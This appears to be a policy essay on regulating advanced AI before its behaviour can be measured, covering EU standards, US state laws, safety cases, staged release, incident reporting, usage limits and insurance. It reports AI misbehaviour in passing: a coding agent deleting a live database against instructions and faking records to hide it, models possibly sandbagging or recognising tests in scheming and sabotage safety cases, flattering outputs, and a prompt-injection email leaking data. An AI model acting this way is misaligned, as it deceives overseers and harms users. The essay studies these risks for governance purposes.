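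For the most advanced general-purpose models, the law is further ahead of the standards. Their providers have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286 (almost 41 months from request to citation), the first standard would be cited in mid-2030.

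In the meantime, the Commission points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Providers that sign it agree to evaluate these models for risks that include helping to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling cyberattacks, manipulating people and escaping human control.

The Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, internally and externally valid, and reproducible. Internal validity means a result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. Evaluators must also try to bring out the model's full capabilities, and providers must involve independent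 outside evaluators unless an exception applies.

These are the right qualities to ask for, but the Code doesn't include a test that has them. External validity is especially hard to show. Even OpenAI, with access to more than a million of its own users' conversations, forecast one kind of misbehaviour at about a twentieth of its actual rate. Providers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as they do under the draft European standards for high-risk systems.

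The Code can be more specific about organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who manages systemic risk. A provider has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. An inspector could check most of this from an organisation chart, a budget and interviews, without measuring the model.

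Following the Code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council describe the legal effect of such codes as limited, and the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act. If a provider follows the Code and the Commission considers its test for dangerous biological knowledge too weak, the provider has to defend the test on its merits, with no agreed method to compare it with. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard instead, the Commission would have to overcome a presumption in the provider's favour.

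### Three state laws and an audit in 2028

Three American states have also passed laws for developers of the most advanced models without waiting for test standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law lets each developer define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the framework must explain how the developer does so and how it incorporates national and international standards.

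An incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. Such incidents would be hard to detect because current methods miss many cases of deception. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with a poor detector may have less to report than one with a good detector.

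New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A 72-hour deadline gets information to the state sooner than a longer one would, but a developer may have to report before it can tell a lasting fault in the model from a rare bad output.

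Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

An auditor needs criteria, such as the accounting rules used to check a company's books. The company does not write those rules, so investors can compare it with others. No equivalent exists for the behaviour of an advanced AI model. At the usual international pace, a test-method standard started in January 2027 would take until about 2030, by which time developers would have gone through two rounds of annual audits.

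The developer's own framework is the most practical basis for the early audits. If a company has promised to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, the auditor can ask for the test records, check their dates and interview the staff. This would catch broken promises, but it could favour vague frameworks. A company that promises to delay any model scoring above a stated limit can fail the audit, while one that promises only to "consider" its test results will almost certainly pass.

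Auditors could also use criteria from ISO/IEC 42001 and the government institutes' guide to benchmark evaluation to help judge whether a company had run its tests competently. But they would have only the company's thresholds or their own judgement to decide whether the results were good enough.

### Three clocks

Standards, models and measurement methods develop at different speeds.

| Process | Example | Time |
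|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | EN 18286, from the Commission's request to citation | Almost 41 months |
| Writing a standard | ISO and IEC standards, from proposal to publication | Usually about 3 years |
| Releasing a new model | OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra | About one every two months |
| Maturing a measurement method | Government institutes, from their first joint test to their guide on benchmark evaluation | 20 months, with no figure yet for how much laboratories differ |

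OpenAI released at least six models in the year between EN 18286's public enquiry and its citation. This pace matters little for a quality management standard, because a company can use the same procedures for each new model. But if a committee took three years to standardise a test method, OpenAI would release about 18 models in that time at the same rate, and the test might no longer work on the later ones.

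Progress in measurement has no fixed timetable, and a new model can undo some of it. Monitoring written reasoning is an example, since OpenAI's models became much better at controlling the form of that reasoning within two releases. Methods that apply to any model last longer, such as the formula for a margin of error and the practice of checking an automated judge against human judgments. A committee could standardise these with less worry about the next release.

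Checking a test against real use also takes time. Suppose a provider wants to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate in use is below *p*. If people use the system *q* times a day and it never fails, the 3/*n* rule gives the number of days needed:

*T* = 3/(*pq*).

A chatbot that handles a million conversations a day would need less than a day to show a failure rate below one in 100,000. A hiring tool that screens 500 applicants a day would need 600 days. If its provider replaced the underlying model every two months, each version would screen only 30,000 applicants, enough to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 at best.

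The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. A chatbot's users may complain about an obvious mistake the same day, but they will miss others. Employers rarely learn which qualified applicants a hiring tool rejected, so its provider could collect 600 days of records and still not know how often the tool had failed.

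## What can a regulator rely on before behaviour can be measured?

A regulator may have to decide whether a company can sell an AI system years before there is an agreed test for it. It can ask the company to argue that the system is safe, limit the first release to a small group of users, watch for harm, or restrict what the system may do. Insurers can also set conditions. Each approach avoids some of the measurements a product standard needs, but still requires some measurement.

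### Assurance cases

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It suits systems that have no agreed test, because the author of the case can combine several kinds of imperfect evidence and explain why together they are enough.

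Google DeepMind published a safety case on whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when they examined it.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside Google, lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming |
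| Argument | Such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model lacks at least one of these |
| Evidence | Published research and threat modelling for the first half of the argument, and tests on stand-in tasks for the second |
| Unresolved doubts | The model may have done badly on purpose, the tests may not resemble real work, and human oversight may be weaker than the case assumes |

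This argument is sensibly structured because it only requires the model to lack one of the two abilities. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory about what scheming requires is wrong, and a 10% chance that each set of tests missed an ability the model has. If the two sets of tests fail independently, the argument has about an 11% chance of being unsound (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). If the model deliberately underperformed on both, the tests fail together and the chance rises to 19%. Most of the 11% comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, which no test of the model can check.

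Barrett and colleagues disputed that theory by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike example alone shows that one badly checked change can do severe damage.

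The reviewers had to set that minimum because DeepMind never defined severe harm in its case. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all 185,000 Google employees, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use.

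METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's cases. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models causing a catastrophe by sabotaging human work was "very low but not negligible". It reached the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, after considering eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help its successors. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the rating but raised two major objections: the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests, and the main evidence that it couldn't carry out ambitious plans was a small survey of Anthropic staff.

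A separate review by METR (2026) covered the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

This pattern should make a regulator uncomfortable, because a safety case has failed if reviewers accept its conclusion for reasons it doesn't contain. The pattern may also be a sign that the author started from the conclusion. A company that has finished an expensive model wants to release it, and its staff can usually find some evidence in favour. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI on these grounds, because most justify a release after development has ended. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the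 dangers throughout the design, not because test planes don't crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only approves a decision that has already been made.

One safeguard is to state beforehand what would defeat each safety claim. METR noted that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would contradict its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Another safeguard is to start the safety case earlier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example for a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose managers are still deciding whether to fund more work. The case lists possible objections alongside the claims, and its conclusion is only that the company could show the agent to be safe once it had built certain controls and collected certain evidence.

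Outside reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Barrett's team wrote three, but the whole review took about four person-months over three months. OpenAI has been releasing a new model about every two months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

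Even an honest developer can leave something out of its own risk report. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms in its February report and has since corrected that report's risk rating from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of these reports, but had not done so for this one. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the draft, which took 24 minutes. Claude found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the report anyway, along with the criticism.

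### Staged release

In a staged release, a provider starts with a small group of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. The provider doesn't need to know the failure rate in advance, but the first stage has to be large enough for a failure to occur, and someone has to notice when it does.

If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of at least one harm in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. If monitoring catches a share *d* of harms, the chance of detecting at least one is approximately 1 − e⁻ᵈⁿᵖ. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the chances are as follows.

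| Uses in the first stage | At least one harm occurs | Monitors see one if they catch half | Monitors see one if they catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | 99% | 63% |

A provider that runs a first stage of 100,000 uses and detects half of all harms will probably see none, and may conclude that it is safe to expand. But seeing none rules out, with 95% confidence, only a harm rate above 3/(*dn*), where *d* is the share of harms detected and *n* is the number of uses. Here that limit is six in 100,000, which would mean 60 harms a day at a million daily uses.

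A larger first stage gives better evidence but hurts more people. If monitors catch a fraction *d* of harms, an average of 1/*d* harms will have happened by the time they catch the first, or two if they catch half and ten if they catch a tenth. The provider also has to decide beforehand what counts as a harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of incidents depends on that definition, such as whether gibberish counts as a failure.

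Delays in reporting can allow many more people to be harmed. Records of AI incidents can lag days to months behind the events, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Suppose the first stage lasts ten days, a harm occurs on the last day, and the report arrives 60 days later. If the provider has meanwhile expanded to a million uses a day, about 600 more people will have suffered the same harm.

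The calculations also assume that early users resemble later ones. Staff and volunteers may word their requests differently from the public, and in tests by Angell and colleagues, wording strongly affected the risk of a harmful answer. A teenager in distress is unlikely to join an early trial of a coding assistant, but may well use a chatbot built on the same model.

Providers also need to control who is in the first stage. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to give defenders time to repair their systems. But a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without its biological weapons filters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes.

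Staged release works only if the provider can return to an earlier stage. Once people have copied a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the expected harm from misuse by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and sometimes higher for open weights.

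A period of public use without serious problems can strengthen an assurance case. METR said that it was more confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable evidence about harms that appear within weeks, but a regulator who has to decide before release will not have this evidence.

### Monitoring and incident reporting

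Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, if the logs record what happened. Suppose an agent that manages a company's email sends customer records to a stranger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three kinds. The system may have a flaw in how developers built it, such as a missing filter on incoming text. Something in the context may have caused the failure, such as an email containing hidden instructions. Or the agent may have misunderstood what its user wanted.

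To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, a record of every tool it used, and documentation of the system and its tools. Bisconti and Galisai would add the exact model version, synchronised clocks and protection against tampering. Public incident databases rarely contain this information, because reporting to them is voluntary and the records may be sensitive.

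Good records don't always reveal the cause of a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly.

Sometimes conversations never reach review. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors also kept the affected conversations out of every review system. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the raw transcripts. It flagged 1,197, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones the search missed.

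Few organisations have to report AI incidents. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), EU law requires some providers and deployers to report them, but the reports go to different authorities that don't have to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of developers.

Public databases therefore depend mostly on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Entries also come from companies' own disclosures. The OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards lists *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) because Anthropic published a risk report. A company that didn't disclose the same risks might not be listed.

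Mengesha and colleagues explain why a count of incidents is not a rate. It combines three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose reports of harm double in a year while use triples. Harm per use has fallen by a third if the share of harm that gets reported is unchanged, but risen by a third if that share has halved. A regulator who has only the reports can't tell which happened, and for most kinds of harm nobody publishes the number of uses.

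The researchers tried their method on chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm. One database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase presumably comes from a few entries that each describe many cases, including one that draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. So a problem could look thousands of times larger because one company decided to publish a number. When the data can't support even a rough estimate, the method's result is "unclassifiable", which is more honest than reporting a rate.

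Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe an attempt to measure the trend in incidents per use for advanced AI as a whole. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents doubled each year while an index of use grew 4.5 times a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. They caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The whole decline would disappear if the share of incidents made public had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, which is possible as AI errors become less newsworthy.

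Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Better logs would not solve this, because each conversation may look harmless by itself.

### Limits on use

A regulator can also restrict what a system may do, so that it needs to know less about the system. Suppose a shop's AI agent may approve at most 200 refunds a day, each of at most €50. The shop can lose no more than €10,000 a day in refunds, even if every decision is wrong. The regulator can work this out without knowing the agent's failure rate or understanding its reasoning.

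Before behaviour can be measured, a regulator has to rely on limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions. Engineers can check these by established methods, as they do conventional safeguards around machinery. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted the database even if it ignored its instructions. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools as a cause of incidents, and mention an agent that left a user's computer unusable after getting broad control of it.

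The regulator still has to know how the harm could come about. An agent that can only read may leak what it reads. For example, researchers have used a malicious email to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal private information. Limiting refunds also does not help customers whose valid claims the agent rejects.

Some products have few permissions that a regulator could restrict. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice with nothing more than the ability to answer. A regulator could ban it from answering medical questions, but enforcing the ban would require a filter that recognises them, and the filter's error rate would also have to be measured. Users will also press for exceptions to any limit that gets in their way.

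### Insurance as a source of standards

Insurers have written safety standards before. In 1894, they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires from electrical equipment. Its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and legislators later wrote it into law. Anaesthesia is an even better example of learning from losses. American insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential malpractice claims, worked out which practices prevented injuries, and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that experts widely credit the project with much of the improvement.

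An insurer can charge a company more for letting its agent write to a live database, or refuse to cover it, without having to decide what level of risk society should accept. But to set the price it needs an estimate of losses. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a year and each mistake costs €1,000. The expected annual loss is €10,000 if the agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, and €100,000 if it gets one in 1,000 wrong.

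Past insurance claims are a poor guide to the risks of AI agents, because the length of tasks these agents can complete is doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues propose using test scores instead, along with data on how much each customer uses AI, but tests do not yet measure AI behaviour reliably. An insurer could charge a higher premium to cover the typical error in OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' misbehaviour, but not the twentyfold error in the worst forecast. Nuclear power is a more hopeful precedent, because insurers priced its risks quite accurately by the 1970s with very little loss data, although reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models.

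Shared failures are a bigger obstacle for insurers than missing data. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault can affect many customers. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and almost never more than 20. If one fault in a shared model affects them all, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

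For now, most insurers haven't priced the risk. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention nor exclude it, and many insurers are responding by adding exclusions. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer explicit cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards, but expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company and many of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have an interest in this market.

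Insurers respond only to losses that someone claims. An applicant who never learns that a hiring tool wrongly rejected her won't sue, so the insurer has no reason to charge the tool's maker more. Standards based on claims would therefore work well for obvious losses, such as deleted databases, but poorly for harms that victims can't see.

### Which kind of ignorance each one tolerates

| Instrument | Can work without knowing | Still has to know | Weakest for |
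|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | A single agreed measure of safety | Whether the argument's assumptions hold | Rare harms, and any the author overlooks |
| Staged release | The failure rate in advance | Whether a harm has occurred | Rare, delayed and irreversible harms |
| Monitoring and reporting | Which failures to expect | How many harms go unnoticed, and total use | Delayed and irreversible harms |
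| Limits on use | How often and why the system fails | How harm could occur, and whether the limits hold | Harms done through ordinary conversation |
| Insurance | Which customer will have a loss | Average losses, and how many could occur together | Catastrophes, and harms nobody claims for |

For harms that are rare and irreversible, such as help with a biological weapon, limits are the best of these options because they can prevent the first one. Staged release and monitoring allow a response only after harm has happened, and insurance can compensate survivors but not undo the damage. An assurance case is also made before release, so it could help a regulator decide which limits a provider may relax, although the evidence for it would be thin.

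Rare harms that are small and easy to notice can be dealt with after they occur. With enough users, monitoring will find a fault that occurs once in a million payments, and the provider can refund the customers. After a few years, an insurer can price the remaining losses, unless the system has changed too much by then.

All of these instruments deal badly with slow harms. If a companion chatbot gradually makes some teenagers more isolated, a first stage of a few weeks will look fine, no incident will appear in a database, and few families will be able to prove a claim. A limit on daily use might help, but nobody could say where to set it without following users for months or years and comparing them with similar teenagers who don't use the chatbot.

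## Should standards be written now or wait for better measurement?

Many teenage chatbot users would be adults by the time researchers had followed them long enough to suggest a sensible daily limit. With most AI standards, committees must similarly choose between writing rules using the measurements they have and waiting for better measurements while people use the systems.

### Reasons to write now

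The classic argument against waiting is in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

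The example also counts against writing early, since a committee at the time would probably have written a standard on dust. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and keeping the ability to change a technology after it has spread. For a standards committee, this means that how easily a standard can be corrected matters at least as much as when it is published.

Some harm has already occurred where no standard was in place. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how the Dutch tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for fraud. The agency wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and parents with immigrant backgrounds were disproportionately affected. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so no outside check forced a correction. A standard alone might not have been enough,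 because someone would still have had to count the false accusations, and the agency that made them also held the records.

When no standard exists, a provider's own documentation tends to become the working definition of compliance, and the first court cases are likely to refer to it. Just Security proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The draft of EN 18286 would fail this test on accuracy because each provider sets its own numerical limits. Publishing a standard early therefore stops companies from defining compliance themselves only if the standard removes some of those choices.

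Early standards can also make later measurement possible. American employers must log workplace injuries using common definitions, which lets researchers compare injury rates across thousands of workplaces. AI incidents have no equivalent, so a rise in reports may reflect more harm, more use or more reporting. Sometimes even a draft standard can prompt better measurement. The seven-laboratory comparison of helmet-testing rigs, for example, began with manufacturers' objections to a proposed rule.

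A committee writing an early standard may choose the wrong things to record. If the standard requires records only of discrete incidents, those records will not show that a chatbot is slowly isolating its users. It would be safer to require raw material that later researchers can reclassify, such as logs, model versions and the number of uses, although keeping conversations for years creates a privacy problem.

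### Reasons to wait

A weak standard can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose 70% of the hiring tools on the market are good enough, and a certifier approves 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. About 72% of the certified tools are good, so an employer learns almost nothing from the certificate. If the employer skips its own trial because of the certificate, applicants are worse off than they would be without it.

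Waiting doesn't remove this problem, because companies already use their own evaluations to reassure people. Abdu and Jacobs want meaningful standards to come before evaluations, with input from experts in the relevant harms and the people affected. This order works for deciding what to measure but less well for setting pass marks, because a committee that has seen no test results can't know what level is achievable.

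Early methods can also last too long. US law forbids hiring practices that cause unjustified disparities between groups. In 1978, federal agencies explained what this meant in guidelines written for paper-and-pencil tests. The best-known part is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. A test that passes 50% of one group and 41% of another has a ratio of 0.82 and complies, even if each group has 10,000 applicants and the 900-person gap is far too large to be chance. If each group has only ten applicants, and five pass in one and three in the other, the ratio is 0.6 and the test breaks the rule, though chance could easily explain the difference. The guidelines let enforcers consider sample size, but a software vendor can still tune its model to score just above 0.8. Just Security notes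 that neither Congress nor the responsible agency has written equivalent rules for machine learning.

That history is also a reason to write standards early. The guidelines gave employers and courts a common measure. Without it, they would have had only the employers' own claims. The main failure was that nobody replaced the guidelines when hiring changed.

Opponents of early standards also point to the cost, which is hardest for small companies to bear. Abdu and Jacobs cite research showing that powerful corporations may favour complex standards because these make it harder for competitors to enter a market. But the lack of a standard is expensive too, since each company must work out for itself what the law requires and defend its answer. This also favours large companies, which can afford more lawyers.

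A fixed test also gives developers a target. Suppose a standard requires 80% on a test of 200 questions, and a model's true accuracy is 78%. The model has about a 27% chance of passing by luck. If the company may try five times with fresh questions and submit its best result, the chance rises to about 80%. A standard can address this by requiring companies to register each attempt in advance and report them all. It is harder to stop a company from training its model on similar questions, which may raise the score without improving the model's work in practice. Private questions that change regularly help, but they somewhat reduce transparency and comparability.

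### Do certified companies do better?

Management system standards are the easiest for committees to write now, so it matters whether they improve anything besides paperwork. The best evidence comes from workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required companies to have certain safety procedures but set no maximum injury rate. The study combines certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

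Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification. To isolate its effect, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a typical workplace has 10 injuries a year, while those about to seek certification have 8. Over the next few years, injuries fall to 8.75 at typical workplaces, to 7 at uncertified workplaces that also started with 8, and to 5.6 at certified ones. Certified workplaces now have 36% fewer injuries than typical ones, but certification caused only a 20% reduction, from 7 to 5.6. A customer looking for a safe supplier can use the 36%. A regulator deciding whether to make certification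 compulsory should use the 20%, or perhaps a lower figure, because companies forced to get a certificate may take it less seriously.

BSI, which published OHSAS 18001 and certifies companies, writes that this research on roughly 300 certified workplaces could "conclusively prove" the benefit of such a standard. That claim is too strong, because matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. A company might, for example, hire a better safety manager in the same year it applies for a certificate. Employers also report the injuries themselves.

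Other studies have found mixed results. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and found better safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability after certification. The gains were larger in companies with complex operations and in those whose production steps depended closely on each other. That is mildly encouraging for AI companies, whose operations are often complex. But at six companies in Iran, three of them certified, injuries were no lower in the certified years, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

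EN 18286 is closer to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Levine and Toffel (2010) matched adopters of ISO 9001 with non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A quality system can therefore help a company a lot without much reducing a harm it wasn't designed to address.

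None of this research counts defects in the products that companies sell, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Workplace injuries are also easier to notice than the failures of many AI systems. A manager usually finds out when a worker breaks an arm, and the company can then change its procedures and see whether injuries fall. The maker of a hiring tool rarely learns about the qualified people the tool rejected, so it would have much less information to use in the same procedures. The 20% figure is a reasonable ground for hope about AI failures that people notice and record, but it is a poor guide to other failures.

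### An approved quality system and a fraudulent implant

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in Europe under a quality system that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved. PIP filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

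Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. Schmitt argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone.

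The Court decided that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from a certifier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

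A duty triggered by evidence of a problem works best when problems are visible. Surgeons can notice ruptured implants, but few people can tell that a hiring tool rejects too many qualified applicants over 55. If auditors of AI companies had only this duty, they might never have a reason to look for such problems.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Its 2017 regulation requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. AI standards could require unannounced visits now. An inspector could compare digital fingerprints of the files to check that customers are using the model the company tested. That would catch a company that, like PIP, gets approval for one product and sells another. Sample testing is harder to copy. A chemist can identify industrial silicone, but an inspector who has confirmed that the model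 is the right one still needs an agreed test of whether it behaves acceptably.

### Who decides when measurement can't?

Even perfect measurement would leave some questions open. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to let people oversee them effectively. Just Security asks what a provider should do if the most accurate system is one that people can't oversee. Tests could measure how much accuracy a simpler system would lose, but people would still have to decide whether better oversight is worth that loss.

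Leaving such choices to standards committees is controversial. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded in a written answer that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". But legislatures also find it hard to settle the details. Canada's proposed AI law left the definition of "high-impact" systems and much else to later regulations. Critics complained that they couldn't judge a law whose actual rules hadn't been written yet, and the bill died in 2025.

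In Europe, the dispute has centred on JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards. In its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of using the committee to promote weak standards with little transparency. By the group's count, reported by Euronews (2025), 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), while 9% represented civil society.

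The European Commission cites a survey with different results, which the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be counted as an independent expert in one and as a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission has no official figures.

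Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, to make consultants disclose their clients, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It relied on two rulings of the Court of Justice. In 2016, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to finished harmonised standards.

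In September 2025, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry, sent the Commission questions and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the bodies produce them. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudswoman, it accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, though not in writing the technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. Its own staff also review AI standards, whereas it has used outside consultants for other laws.

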